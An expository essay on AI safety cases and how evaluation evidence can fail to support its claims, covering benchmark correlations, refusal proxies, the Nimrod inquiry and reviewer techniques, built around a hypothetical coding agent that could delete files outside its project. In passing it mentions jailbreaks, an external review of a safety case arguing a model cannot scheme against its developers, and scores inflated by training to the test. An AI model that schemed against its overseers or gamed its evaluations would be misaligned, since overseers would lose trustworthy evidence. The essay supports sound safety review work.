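AgentHarm scores did agree with a separate test in which Wang and colleagues used known tricks, or jailbreaks, to get models to answer forbidden questions. The correlation was 0.72 after they adjusted for general knowledge. One would hope for this agreement, since both tests concern compliance with harmful requests, but with only 19 models the interval around the correlation runs from 0.17 to 0.97. Small samples can mislead, as in an earlier result where R-Judge and AgentHarm seemed to conflict, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models that became 0.02 across eighteen.

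### One score for several behaviours

A benchmark can also contain valid items and still produce a total score that measures no single property. HarmBench is a collection of requests for harmful content, and Stanford's HELM Safety leaderboard reports one HarmBench score for each model. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) examined whether that score measures a single tendency to refuse harmful requests. They describe the inference much as Toulmin would, with the passes and failures as the data, the claim that a higher-scoring model refuses harmful requests more consistently, and the warrant that a single tendency lies behind all the answers.

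If the warrant holds, one number per model, combined with the difficulty of each item, should be enough to predict which items the model passes. Stewart and colleagues took the results of 81 models on 398 items, hid a fifth of the results, and tried to predict them. They measured error by log-loss, which penalises confident wrong predictions. The best method with one number per model had an error of 0.322. Giving each model three numbers, one for each type of item in HarmBench, reduced the error to 0.258.

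The three types of item are direct requests, requests inside a longer scenario, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. The copyright items stood out most. Stewart and colleagues observe that whether a model reproduces a song lyric depends largely on whether it memorised the lyric in training, so a model that hasn't memorised it can pass without refusing. When they left out these items, two numbers still predicted results better than one, but the improvement was small, from 0.293 to 0.278. For a claim about dangerous requests, it may be enough to drop the copyright items and report the other two types separately.

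A model that refused all 298 other requests but reproduced protected text every time would score 75%. So would a model that never reproduced protected text but helped with 100 of the dangerous requests. A model that complied with all 56 requests about chemical and biological harm and refused everything else would score 86%. Any of these scores might be acceptable for ranking models roughly overall, but none could support a safety case about biological weapons.

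Stewart and colleagues also compared OpenAI's models with Anthropic's. Among models with the same estimated tendency to refuse, the developer should not affect the chance of passing an item. The developer did affect it on 13 items when they used a single score, but on only one when they scored the three types separately. This fits the idea that the single score mixes different behaviours, though they warn that real differences between the developers could also contribute.

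Stewart and colleagues' conclusions apply to HELM's version of HarmBench, in which two AI models grade the answers. The researchers counted an answer as a pass only if both graders gave it a perfect grade. HarmBench's own scoring might give a different pattern. The leaderboard offered no good alternative, because the tested models passed between 92% and 94% of items on average on the three other datasets that plausibly measure refusal, which left too little variation to study.

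### From a test score to real harm

Safety benchmarks usually measure a proxy that is easier to observe than harm itself. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks and describes a "proxy-of-a-proxy" structure. Benchmark creators first reduce an idea such as safety to a set of prompts, then reduce the model's answers to a number, and each step needs its own justification.

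| Feature | Benchmarks, out of 210 |
|---|---|
| Test only risks that were already well understood | 170 (81%) |
| Report mainly a pass or failure rate | 166 (79%) |
| Use single exchanges only | 143 (68%) |
| Base definitions or proxies on an established framework or standard | 79 (38%) |
| Distinguish between levels of severity | 36 (17%) |

Yu and colleagues classified the benchmarks by hand and regard the counts as indicative. The figure for single exchanges is perhaps the most important for relevance. A result from isolated prompts can support a claim about isolated prompts, but it is weak evidence about a model that works for hours with tools, or about a user who approaches a forbidden subject gradually over thirty messages. If a benchmark also counts an insult and a set of weapon instructions as one failure each, a lower failure rate may not mean less expected harm.

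### Knowledge tests and dangerous tasks

Tests of dangerous biological knowledge are especially important proxies in safety cases because developers cannot ethically test the outcome they fear. A typical test consists of multiple-choice questions about laboratory methods and troubleshooting failed experiments. Developers use the results to judge whether the model would give real help to someone trying to cause harm, but that person would also have to get the information out of the model, understand it, and succeed at physical work that no written exam covers.

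Developers sometimes acknowledge the distinction. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) places the Beam model among the best performers on the Virology Capabilities Test and explains that the test measures "risk-relevant virology knowledge rather than end-to-end biological misuse capability". The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) acknowledges the distinction in the name of a test, the Meta BioKnowledge Proxy, which has 300 multiple-choice questions. Some of them are about tacit knowledge, meaning skills that people usually acquire by doing the work. Choosing the best description of a skill from a list is easier than teaching the skill to a beginner, so even a well-written multiple-choice question about tacit knowledge tests only part of it.

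How much the gap matters depends on whether the score is used to argue that a model has a capability or that it lacks one. A high score does not establish that a model could help with an attack, although a cautious developer may reasonably strengthen its safeguards because of it. A low score can be good evidence that the model could not help if the knowledge tested is necessary for the task, the person has no other source for it, and the model tried to answer. Under those conditions, leaving the task's other steps out of the test errs on the safe side, because they make causing harm even harder.

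A capability benchmark measures what a model knows only if the model tries to answer, and this condition can fail badly. Desai and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 1,000 questions from WMDP, a benchmark of knowledge relevant to weapons, and it refused 666 of them. They counted refusals as wrong answers, so the model could not have scored above 33.4%, on a test where guessing would score about 25%. The score therefore mostly measures refusal. Testing a helpful-only variant would reduce this problem.

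Test-taking skill can instead raise a score, making a model look more knowledgeable than it is. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of whether removing dangerous material from training data makes models safer, found that models could guess many answers in WMDP's biology section from the options alone. The researchers excluded every question that three other models had answered correctly without seeing the question, which left 868. Inflated scores are a cautious error when the claim is that a model lacks a capability, but they could hide a real success when the claim is that filtering removed the knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* also notes that the biology questions do not test dangerous capability directly, since that may require other skills, such as interpreting images and using tools.

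Researchers can get closer to the useful claim by measuring uplift, which is how much a model's help improves what people achieve. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) measures it in novices, who work on several of the same knowledge tests and some coding tasks. The results therefore also depend on how well people question the model and use its replies. However, all the tasks take place on a computer, so they only show improvement in answering questions and writing programs. A developer who cites the paper for a claim about physical laboratory work still has to argue that the improvement would carry over to the laboratory.

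### Different meanings of safety

The strongest defence of safety benchmarks against the correlation studies is that nobody should expect them to agree. "Bias" can mean relying on a stereotype, treating equally qualified people unequally, or producing unequal outcomes for two groups. A model or a person can do well on one of these and badly on another. Desai and colleagues do not regard weak agreement between safety benchmarks as evidence of poor construction, and say that it may arise because creators define a concept differently but validly.

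They also point out that a measure can be useful even if its parts don't rise and fall together. For example, doctors assess newborn babies with the Apgar score, which adds up five signs, including heart rate and breathing. A safety score could work similarly if someone chose its components because each mattered, and showed that the total helped with some decision. Wang and colleagues similarly concede that the agent benchmarks could all be valid despite ranking models differently, since they test different behaviours.

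This is a good defence of the benchmarks, but it does not help a developer who cites one carelessly. If "bias" has several legitimate meanings, a result under one of them supports a claim only about that one. If a developer cites BBQ to support the claim that "the model is unbiased", the safety case has a relevance gap whether BBQ is a poor measure of bias or a good measure of one kind. The developer can close the gap by stating the narrower meaning in the claim, and the reviewer can then decide whether it is the one that matters for the product.

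A correlation between two benchmarks describes how their scores vary across models, whereas a safety case concerns how safe one particular model is. Two tests of file safety could rank twenty agents in exactly the same order even if one test is so easy that the worst agent scores 95%. Despite the matching rankings, a score of 96% on the easy test would be no reason to trust an agent.

### When a proxy can serve

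None of this rules out proxies. Doctors treat high blood pressure because they have evidence that links it to strokes, and an AI developer can use a proxy on the same terms. Yu and colleagues recommend anchoring benchmarks in data from real use, and offer a simple calculation as an illustration:

Estimated exposure = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real queries in that category

They apply it to Claude 3 Haiku, with refusal rates from a benchmark and query shares from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The model refused 97.8% of test prompts about self-harm and 95.1% of those about hate and toxicity. Self-harm made up 0.05% of real queries and hate 0.14%. The estimates are about 11 failures per million queries for self-harm and 69 for hate. (Their published figures for violence and for sexual content do not follow from the formula, so these two categories make the safer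 example.)

The calculation gives decision-makers a more meaningful number than a refusal rate. It also makes explicit a testable assumption, that the model refuses real users about as often as it refuses the benchmark's prompts. But it leaves out how serious each failure is, and users determined to cause harm may write prompts very different from the benchmark's.

A proxy can also become less reliable over time. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, connects this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. For example, a refusal score might be a fair guide to caution in a model that was not trained on similar prompts. If the developer trains the next model on thousands of prompts in the same style, the score may rise without any change in how the model responds to real users. Evidence that the proxy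 worked for the earlier model would not establish that it works for the later one.

The coding agent's company could also use a proxy. It could run the agent in a test environment that records every attempt to delete a file, blocks attempts outside the project folder, and otherwise works like a customer's computer. The measured claim would be that the agent never tried to delete a file outside the project folder in 500 realistic tasks. An agent cannot delete a file without attempting to, so attempts are a conservative proxy for deletions, provided that the recorder catches every way the agent could delete a file. The company can test this by deleting files itself through the shell, a script and a background process, and checking that each attempt appears in the log.

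## Why more testing does not show that evidence is irrelevant

Companies often respond to doubts about their evidence by offering to collect more. If a reviewer questions whether 500 passed tasks show that the coding agent leaves outside files alone, the company can run 5,000. Running more tasks helps if 500 were too few, but not if the tasks don't check whether the agent leaves those files alone.

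### Why a test cannot check its own relevance

The argument has three premises:

1. A test result describes how the tested system behaved under the conditions of the test.
2. A linking premise describes how that system and those conditions relate to something outside the test, such as a newer version, a different configuration or another property.
3. The tested system would have behaved the same way whether or not that relation holds.

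A pass therefore gives the linking premise no support, and neither does repeating the test. Version 2.0 would have completed its 500 tasks in the same way even if the company had never built version 2.1, so the company cannot learn what the later retraining did by observing version 2.0.

A different test can examine a linking premise. For example, the company could run the same tasks on both versions and measure the difference between them, which is what the premise concerns. But this comparison needs its own linking premise, that the chosen tasks resemble what customers ask for. The company could check this against a sample of customers' requests, and would then have to assume that next month's requests will be similar. At some point it has to give a reason for believing a premise it has not tested.

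### What repeated passes can add

Reviewers are often unsure whether a test is relevant, and then repeated passes do raise their confidence a little. Suppose the reviewer in the earlier invented calculation again starts with a probability of 0.70 that the agent is safe. This time she cannot tell from the company's report whether the shell was on, and she puts the probability that the test is relevant, b, at 0.7. As before, a safe agent passes a relevant test 95% of the time and an unsafe one 10% of the time. Both pass an irrelevant test 95% of the time.

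An unsafe agent's overall chance of passing once is therefore 0.7 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.95, or 0.355. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.355, about 2.7, and one pass raises her belief that the agent is safe to about 0.86. If the agent passes the whole set n times in a row, the likelihood ratio becomes:

1 / [b × (0.10 / 0.95)^n + (1 − b)]

The first term in the square brackets shrinks towards zero as the number of passes grows, because an unsafe agent is unlikely to keep passing a relevant test. The second term stays the same, because an unsafe agent passes an irrelevant test as often as a safe one does. So the likelihood ratio cannot exceed 1 / (1 − b), which is about 3.3 here, and her belief cannot rise above about 0.89.

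| Passes in a row | Test certainly relevant | 70% chance, the same for all runs | 70% chance, separate for each run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 0.995 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 0.9995 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| Endless | 1 | 0.89 | 1 |

All the runs used the same set-up, so they are either all relevant or all irrelevant. A reviewer who mistakenly treats each run's relevance as independent would get the values in the last column.

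She would learn much more by looking up whether the shell was on. If she did so after a single pass, her belief would rise to 0.96 if the shell was on and return to 0.70 if it was off. To reach 0.99 through repeated passes alone, she would have to start out about 98% sure that the test was relevant.

Her belief that the test is relevant falls from 0.70 to 0.63 after one pass, because a relevant test was more likely than an irrelevant one to produce a failure. If the agent had failed, that belief would have risen to 0.93, and her belief that the agent is safe would have dropped to 0.15.

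Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, analysed a similar problem with witnesses at an identity parade. They assumed that at a fair parade, a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. They also assumed that one parade in a hundred is so biased that each witness has a 90% chance of choosing the suspect, guilty or not. If the chance of guilt starts at 50%, no number of unanimous witnesses can raise it to 95%. Beyond a certain number, each further witness who agrees lowers it, because such agreement is much more likely at a biased parade than at a fair one. Gunn and colleagues note that ancient Jewish law acquitted a defendant whom the judges unanimously found guilty.

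The coding agent's figures level off instead of falling because a safe agent passes equally often whether or not the test is relevant. Suppose instead that an irrelevant test passes every agent every time, as it would if the shell was off and the company counted only outside deletions. Belief that the agent is safe then peaks at about 0.88 after two passes and drops to about 0.73 after fifty. Even a safe agent would fail a relevant test two or three times in fifty, for unrelated reasons, so fifty straight passes suggest that no agent can fail this test.

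More testing helps if the new tests do not share the old test's weakness. If three teams build three different tests, each with an independent 70% chance of being relevant, the last column of the table is correct and three passes justify a belief of 0.98. But if all three teams tested version 2.0, a single change in version 2.1 could make all their results irrelevant.

### Attacking the system and attacking the argument

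The company could test the claim directly by letting testers attack the real product, as long as the attack runs on the deployed configuration and targets the claimed property. If testers get version 2.1, with its shell, to delete a folder of photographs outside the project, the claim is false and nobody needs to discuss linking premises. If they try hard and fail, that is good evidence for the claim. An attack that meets neither condition only adds more results of the kind the company already has.

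| Attack | If it succeeds | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Testers try to make version 2.1, with its shell, delete outside files | The claim is false | The claim gains support, depending on how hard they tried |
| Testers try to make version 2.0, without a shell, damage files | Version 2.0 is careless, and version 2.1 may be too | The company has another result from the wrong system |
| Testers try to get version 2.1 to help with fraud | Its refusals are weak | The company has another result about refusals |

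Even the right attack may leave the irrelevant evidence in the safety case. If the attack succeeds, the company may fix the command that went wrong and keep citing the 500 tasks. If it fails, readers may count the 500 tasks as a second reason for confidence. To get the tasks removed, someone has to challenge the argument by asking whether the company could have obtained all its results even if the claim were false.

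Outside reviewers took this approach with a Google DeepMind safety case, which argued that a model was unable to scheme (work secretly against its developers). *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes how the reviewers individually read the case to note concerns, checked its logic, searched for counterclaims and weighed its evidence. None of these steps required a new test of the model.

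Attacking the argument cannot show whether version 2.1 deletes files, so it does not replace attacks on the product. But for some claims, such as those about biological weapons, testers cannot carry out a full attack on the system.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 an RAF Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The most likely cause was fuel that overflowed during air-to-air refuelling and reached a hot-air duct. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), an independent inquiry by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, found that one of the wider causes was the aircraft's safety case, which the manufacturer, BAE Systems, and the Ministry of Defence had produced between 2001 and 2005.

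In the review's executive summary, reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, Haddon-Cave blames a widespread assumption among those involved that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. This assumption led them to treat the safety case as paperwork. He concludes that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the accident.

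Thirty years of flights by the real aircraft in real use still left a relevance gap, because the aircraft had changed. The manufacturer added an air-conditioning system that used the hot duct in about 1979, and permanent equipment for air-to-air refuelling in about 1989. Much of the thirty-year record therefore came from a different configuration. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, adds that the RAF flew the ageing fleet more heavily from the late 1990s. The record also included other accidents in which the fleet had lost aircraft.

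The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* lists errors in the Nimrod safety case, including these:

| Statement in the safety case | The actual aircraft |
|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system protected the area where the fire later started | The area had neither |
| The hot duct was in use only while the engines were starting | Crews used it routinely throughout flights |
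| Insulation kept the surface of the ducts cooler | The insulation had gaps, and some parts had none |
| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | By 2006 operational Nimrods had about one such leak a fortnight |

Not all of these errors are relevance gaps, since the statement about fire suppression was false. The statement about insulation is closer to one, because the ducts did have insulation, but it could prevent a fire only if it covered all the hot surfaces and was in good condition. Another thousand safe flights would have corrected none of these errors and would only have strengthened the belief that the aircraft was safe anyway.

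### Why organisations overlook relevance gaps

People tend to question favourable results less than unfavourable ones. The Nimrod's safe flights reassured the organisations involved, but its fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s did not alarm them. In November 2004, while the safety case was still being prepared, an air-conditioning duct ruptured on another Nimrod. Haddon-Cave says this should have been a wake-up call. He found that people writing military safety cases generally argued that a system was safe without examining what might make it unsafe. This evidence comes from one inquiry, so it cannot show how common the habit is elsewhere. Testers can resist the habit, as METR did when it looked for spurious failures behind its reassuring results for OpenAI's o1.

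Haddon-Cave recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases", to remind the people writing them that their job was to manage risk, not assume safety. Feakins and colleagues report that the Ministry of Defence reviewed and rejected risk cases, and the Military Aviation Authority still defines a safety case as an argument that a system is safe. Feakins and colleagues also discuss the more radical view of Greenblatt, who works on AI alignment, that safety cases harm people's reasoning and developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. His approach might reduce the temptation to argue for a fixed conclusion. But evidence is even harder to check for relevance without a stated claim, and collecting more of the same kind is subject to the limit calculated above.

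Relevance gaps also persist because the people who know the system often do not write the argument. Haddon-Cave found that nobody at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrod's home base, had helped write the aircraft's safety case, and very few people there knew it existed. Aircrew could have corrected the statement about the duct, and maintenance staff could have corrected the one about leaks. At an AI company, the engineer who switched off the shell may never see the sentence that cites her results.

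Independent review did not correct this. According to Haddon-Cave, QinetiQ, the independent adviser, approved BAE Systems' work without reading any of its reports. BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards open, including the one that destroyed the aircraft, and had not disclosed how many were open. Reviewers who read the reports can still miss evidence that does not support its claim if they check only the process. A former railway inspector, quoted in Haddon-Cave's speech, told an earlier inquiry that auditors tended to follow paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case was adequate.

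Authors get much of their evidence by citing earlier documents. In his speech, Haddon-Cave describes safety cases for older military equipment as "archaeology", because they often consisted of design and compliance documents from decades earlier. They described the equipment as it was designed and ignored how it had aged. Citations also tend to lose detail. An author might write "file safety: passed, see the version 2.0 report", and the next author might copy that line without opening the report and learning that the agent had no shell. xAI's card for Grok 4 Fast contains a stray sentence about training another model, which suggests that AI developers reuse text in much the same way.

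Existing benchmarks may also influence what developers measure, since downloading a test is much easier than building one. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five people who had developed safety benchmarks for *Between Rigor and Reality*. The interviewees often did not know whether anyone used their benchmarks or for what purpose, so they could not warn a company that cited one for the wrong claim. Only one regularly updated his benchmark, and he also estimated an expiry date for each dataset he published. Another had planned to improve his, but lost the incentive because he did not know whether anyone had adopted it.

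The interviews also provide some evidence against the idea that benchmarks determine what companies measure. Participants who worked in industry told Li and colleagues that they based important decisions on internal evaluations rather than published benchmarks. These evaluations drew on red-teaming, user logs and user feedback, and companies rarely share them, so outsiders may see only the benchmark scores. Five people, recruited mainly through the researchers' contacts and social media, are too few to settle the question. They worked on subjects such as bias and mental health, and tests for weapons or hacking may be different.

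Short release schedules probably make all these problems worse, though the evidence for this is weaker. A company with a week left before release can rerun its 500 tasks with one command, while a new test environment with a shell might take a month to build. Developers also test near-final checkpoints, which suggests time pressure because it lets them publish results on the day of release.

But more time may not be enough. Haddon-Cave found that BAE Systems rushed its work on the Nimrod safety case and cut corners. Yet the whole project took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage of the review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. In that time, someone could have asked the crews at Kinloss when they used the duct.

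## How reviewers check whether evidence fits its claim

To find a relevance gap, a reviewer has to compare what the testers did with what the safety case needs, which are usually described in different documents. The five steps below organise this comparison. Each step comes from or adapts an existing source, but nobody has tested the combination.

1. Write the measured claim from the raw test report, not from the safety case. Bloomfield and Rushby ask for a separate measured claim. Going back to the raw report is an addition, because details such as the missing shell tend to disappear when authors copy results from one document to another.
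2. Compare the measured claim with the useful claim on system, version, configuration, property and conditions. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's rule on configuration consistency covers version and configuration, research on construct validity covers the property, and the conditions belong to the scope that Buhl and colleagues require.
3. Write down a linking premise for each difference. These premises are Toulmin's warrants, which Bloomfield and Rushby want developers to justify in writing.
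4. Ask which result would have counted against the useful claim, and how probable the actual result would be if that claim were false. The first question adapts an item from STREAM, a checklist for reporting AI tests, which Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied to three published reports. The second question comes from Good's measure of support.
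5. Look for evidence about each linking premise, including evidence that it is false. In 2011 Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, in *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments*, proposed using the weak points of an argument as a guide to where contrary evidence might exist.

### The procedure applied to the coding agent

Suppose the coding agent's safety case contains the line "File safety: 500 of 500 tasks passed". The reviewer asks for the raw test report and learns that the testers ran version 2.0 on short tasks in a fresh test environment, with an editing tool and no shell. After each task, a script compared the names of all files outside the project folder with a list from before the task, and recorded a failure only if a name had disappeared.

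Her measured claim is therefore that version 2.0, with an editing tool and no shell, made no file name outside the project folder disappear in 500 short tasks. She sets it beside the useful claim:

| | Measured claim | Useful claim | Linking premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | The company's coding agent | The same agent | None needed |
| Version | 2.0 | 2.1 | Version 2.1 is no more likely to delete outside files |
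| Configuration | Editing tool only | Editing tool and shell | The shell does not make such deletions more likely |
| Property | No file name disappears | The agent deletes no file | The agent never replaces a deleted file with a new one of the same name |
| Conditions | Short tasks, nearly empty disk | Long jobs on a customer's computer | Longer jobs and fuller disks make no difference |

The comparison reveals a new problem with file names, which the company can fix by also comparing the files' contents. The fourth step reveals a more serious problem. Only a missing file outside the folder could have counted against the claim, and the editing tool's block made that impossible, so the likelihood ratio is 1. The reviewer can stop here, because no agent could have failed the test, and proving that versions 2.0 and 2.1 behave identically would not change that. The results do support the narrower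 claim that the editing tool's block worked 500 times.

Suppose the company reruns the tasks on version 2.0 with the shell switched on, and again no outside file disappears. This time a careless agent could have deleted one, so the premise about versions becomes important. The engineers' list of changes shows that they retrained the agent to ask fewer questions, so the reviewer has the company run both versions on the same 50 tasks. Version 2.0 stops to ask before a deletion in twelve tasks, and version 2.1 in one. Neither version deletes an outside file, but the comparison counts against the premise because those questions gave the user a chance to prevent a mistake.

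Hawkins and colleagues list four ways to deal with such a doubt. The developer can change the system, restrict how people use it, add an independent source of evidence, or strengthen the evidence it has. Here the company could restore the questions, remove the shell, or run all 500 tasks on version 2.1. Running the tasks would probably take the least work.

The refusal benchmark needs less work. An agent that is careless with files could get the same score as a careful one, so the company should stop citing the benchmark for this claim.

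### Assurance claim points

Safety case writers can make the reviewer's job easier by justifying, as they write, how each piece of evidence supports its claim. Hawkins and colleagues found that writers often included any material that might bear on safety, without explaining its relevance. They recommend writing two connected arguments. The safety argument covers only the hazards and how the developer controls them, and the confidence argument explains why a sceptic should believe the safety argument.

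An assurance claim point connects the two. It is a small black square on a line of the diagram, with a label that leads to the part of the confidence argument defending that line. There are three types of line to defend:

| Line in the diagram | What the author asserts by drawing it | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| From a claim to its subclaims | The subclaims are enough to establish the claim | Ruling out mistakes and user requests rules out every deletion |
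| From a claim to its context | The context is correct for this claim | The product description matches version 2.1 |
| From a claim to its evidence | The evidence is enough to support the claim | The 500 tasks show that the agent makes no such mistakes |

When a safety argument links a claim to evidence, the author has to show that the evidence is trustworthy and that it is appropriate to the claim. Hawkins and colleagues think trustworthiness is generally easier to argue, and they separate the two so that authors address both. For each, the author gives reasons for confidence, lists the remaining doubts, and explains why they are acceptable. A doubt is acceptable if contrary evidence is unlikely to exist, or if the rest of the safety argument does not depend much on the point in doubt.

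In one example, the safety argument for an imaginary insulin pump relies on a design document. A word processor might have corrupted the document, which is a doubt about its trustworthiness. A patient might have altered the pump so that even an accurate document no longer describes it, which is a doubt about the document's appropriateness. The risk of citing the wrong version of the document is classified under trustworthiness, although the only problem with a genuine document about an older pump is its relevance. A reviewer who uses this scheme should therefore look for version mismatches under both headings.

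Assurance claim points are good at exposing missing premises. If the company had to fill in the "appropriate" heading for its 500 tasks, it would have to mention the shell or leave a visible blank. They are less effective against a false premise that the author defends confidently. Hawkins and colleagues also recommend checking whether separate lines of argument share a weakness, which would reveal that three different sets of tests had all used version 2.0. Defending every line of argument in a large safety case may be impractical, so they suggest starting with the parts that matter most for reducing risk. They report clearer and shorter safety arguments, but only from "preliminary experience".

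The technique has since become part of Goal Structuring Notation. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *GSN Community Standard Version 3* (2021) lets authors put the square on the evidence, to defend its quality, or on the line, to defend its connection to the claim. The standard warns that reviewers can easily challenge valid evidence when the fault is in the inference. If the reviewer crosses out the 500 results, the company can prove that they are genuine and consider the matter closed, but it has to explain why they are relevant if she crosses out the line above them instead.

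### A list of common fallacies

A reviewer can also check a safety case against a list of known mistakes in reasoning. Greenwell, Knight and colleagues compiled one in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (2006) after studying three industrial safety cases. Two of the researchers read each case separately, marked any reasoning they thought faulty, and then agreed on a joint list. They judged only the reasoning, not whether the systems were safe.

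Reviewers found 29 faults in a safety case for reducing the vertical distance between aircraft over Europe, 14 in a preliminary case for the whole of European airspace, and two in a case for storing radioactive waste in Swiss clay. About two-thirds of the 29 concerned relevance, and 16 were instances of "using the wrong reasons". One passage gave four premises to show that the design of flight-crew training was valid. Three of them stated only that parts of the training had been specified, but a complete specification can still describe a course that teaches pilots the wrong things.

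Fifteen of those 16 instances repeated a single inference, so there were fewer distinct mistakes than the total suggests. The repetition shows how using a standard form of argument can repeat one relevance gap throughout a safety case.

For the list itself, Greenwell and colleagues combined five general lists of fallacies and removed those unlikely to appear in a safety argument, such as appeals to emotion. That left 33 fallacies in eight groups. At least five could describe the coding agent's case:

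| Fallacy | How the company might commit it |
|---|---|
| Irrelevant premise | It cites a refusal score for a claim about files |
| Unjustified comparison | It treats versions 2.0 and 2.1 as alike without giving a reason |
| Unrepresentative sample | All 500 tasks are short |
| Oversimplification | It never shows that the test environment resembles a customer's computer |
| Equivocation | "The agent" means version 2.0 in the evidence and version 2.1 in the claim |

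At first they sorted the fallacies by the type of fault, such as irrelevant premises. They gave this up partly because a reviewer would have to know the fault before she could look it up. Another difficulty was that extra evidence could repair some of the arguments in the category for irrelevant premises. Extra evidence can also close a relevance gap where a premise is missing.

Reviewers can use the list to find only problems that show in the wording of the argument. If the company wrote only "500 of 500 tasks passed", a reviewer could not notice an unjustified comparison between versions, because the safety case would mention only one version. She would still need the raw test report to find the problem.

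### Searching for defeaters

A reviewer can deliberately search for reasons to doubt each step of a safety argument, called defeaters. In *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2025) collected defeaters from two decades of published work, which yielded six safety arguments from ten papers. They write each defeater as a clause beginning with "unless". For example, a drone's battery has enough charge to complete the flight unless the battery monitor is uncalibrated.

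The same form suits linking premises. For the coding agent, a reviewer might write:

- Version 2.1 treats files as version 2.0 did, unless the retraining removed the questions that used to prevent deletions.
- Version 2.1 treats files as version 2.0 did, unless the supplier has updated the underlying model since the tests.
- The shell makes no difference, unless the agent runs a clean-up command in the wrong folder.

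Gohar and colleagues sort defeaters into seven groups: logic, operating context, evidence, requirements, system structure, deliberate attack and uncertainty. Relevance gaps appear in more than one group. A wind limit based on tests without turbulence comes under evidence. Inferring that a drone with rotors can fly a mission because a fixed-wing drone flew it comes under logic. No group is specifically for evidence from an earlier version of the system, so a reviewer who followed the categories mechanically might not think to check for it. Gohar and colleagues warn that fixed categories could limit people's creativity, and they expect others to add to the list.

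A deliberate search is useful mainly because it counters the tendency to look for confirmation. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) applies the same approach to writing the safety case, by having developers look for ways the system may not be safe. Kelly, who co-wrote the 2011 paper on assurance claim points with Hawkins, had earlier devised a staged review that ends with "argument criticism and defeat", according to *Integrating Confidence and Assurance Arguments*.

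How strongly a search that finds nothing supports a claim depends on how thorough the search was. Graydon's *Formal Assurance Arguments* gives the example of a householder who concludes there is no car in her garage because she opened it, looked inside and saw none. Her reasoning is sound to the extent that she looked properly. By the same standard, one part of the insulin pump example is weak. Part of its case against the worry about altered pumps is that there are no reports of tampering, which means little unless someone asked patients or inspected their pumps. A reviewer of the coding agent should likewise record which documents she read and whom she questioned, so that others can judge how much weight to give "no defeaters found".

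### Why formal checks accept irrelevant evidence

Software can confirm that an argument's conclusion follows from its premises, and some researchers want to translate safety cases into symbolic logic for this purpose. The coding agent's argument would pass such a check:

1. The agent passed the file-safety tests.
2. Any agent that passed the file-safety tests leaves outside files alone.
3. Therefore the agent leaves outside files alone.

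The third line follows from the other two, but a proof checker cannot detect that the second is false, or that "the agent" refers to version 2.0 in the first line and version 2.1 in the third. Graydon illustrates this with a fictional company called Desert Bank. From the premises that Desert Bank is a bank and that banks are next to rivers, a logic program proves that Desert Bank is next to a river. He also describes an engineer who enters a limit on a program's running time as a formal premise and cites unit tests as evidence, although unit tests check whether pieces of a program give correct results. The checker accepts the premise because it cannot evaluate the evidence behind it.

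More careful notation helps to some extent. If the company has to use separate symbols for the two versions, the proof fails until someone adds a premise that connects them. Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues, in *Automatically Detecting Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, propose a check of this kind for arguments by analogy. Their software would look for the following pattern, in which x is the new system and y the old one:

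isAlike(x, y) ∧ isSafe(y) ⇒ isSafe(x)

The software would then flag the missing justification. An author could supply it by adding the premise isMinor(differenceOf(x, y)), meaning that the difference between the systems is minor. The check would catch a company that forgot to mention the change from version 2.0 to 2.1. But a company that wrongly believed the change was minor would add the premise and pass, because the software cannot tell whether a premise is true.

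The best argument for formal checking is that it could save experts' time. Graydon attributes this view to Rushby, who proposed in 2010 to have machines check the logic and reserve human review for matters that require judgement. Rushby acknowledged that the benefit was a hypothesis to test. Graydon objects that experts cannot judge premises in isolation. A running time measured on the assumption that nothing interrupts the program may look harmless until a reader sees which claim depends on it. The statement that version 2.0 passed 500 tasks is also unobjectionable by itself.

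It is also unclear whether formal checks address a common problem. Graydon surveyed 20 papers that proposed some kind of formal argument and found no substantial evidence of benefit in any of them. Only one tried to show that real safety cases contain the errors a checker could catch, by citing the study of three industrial cases. None of the seven kinds of fallacy in that study was strictly formal.

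### How reliably reviewers find these faults

There is little evidence on this. The study by Greenwell and colleagues is informative because two people marked the same documents independently, but they did so to collect as many faults as possible, not to measure their agreement.

| Safety case | Marked by A | Marked by B | Marked by both | Agreed total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical distance between aircraft | 15 | 18 | 4 | 29 |
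| Whole European airspace | 10 | 8 | 4 | 14 |
| Radioactive waste store | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

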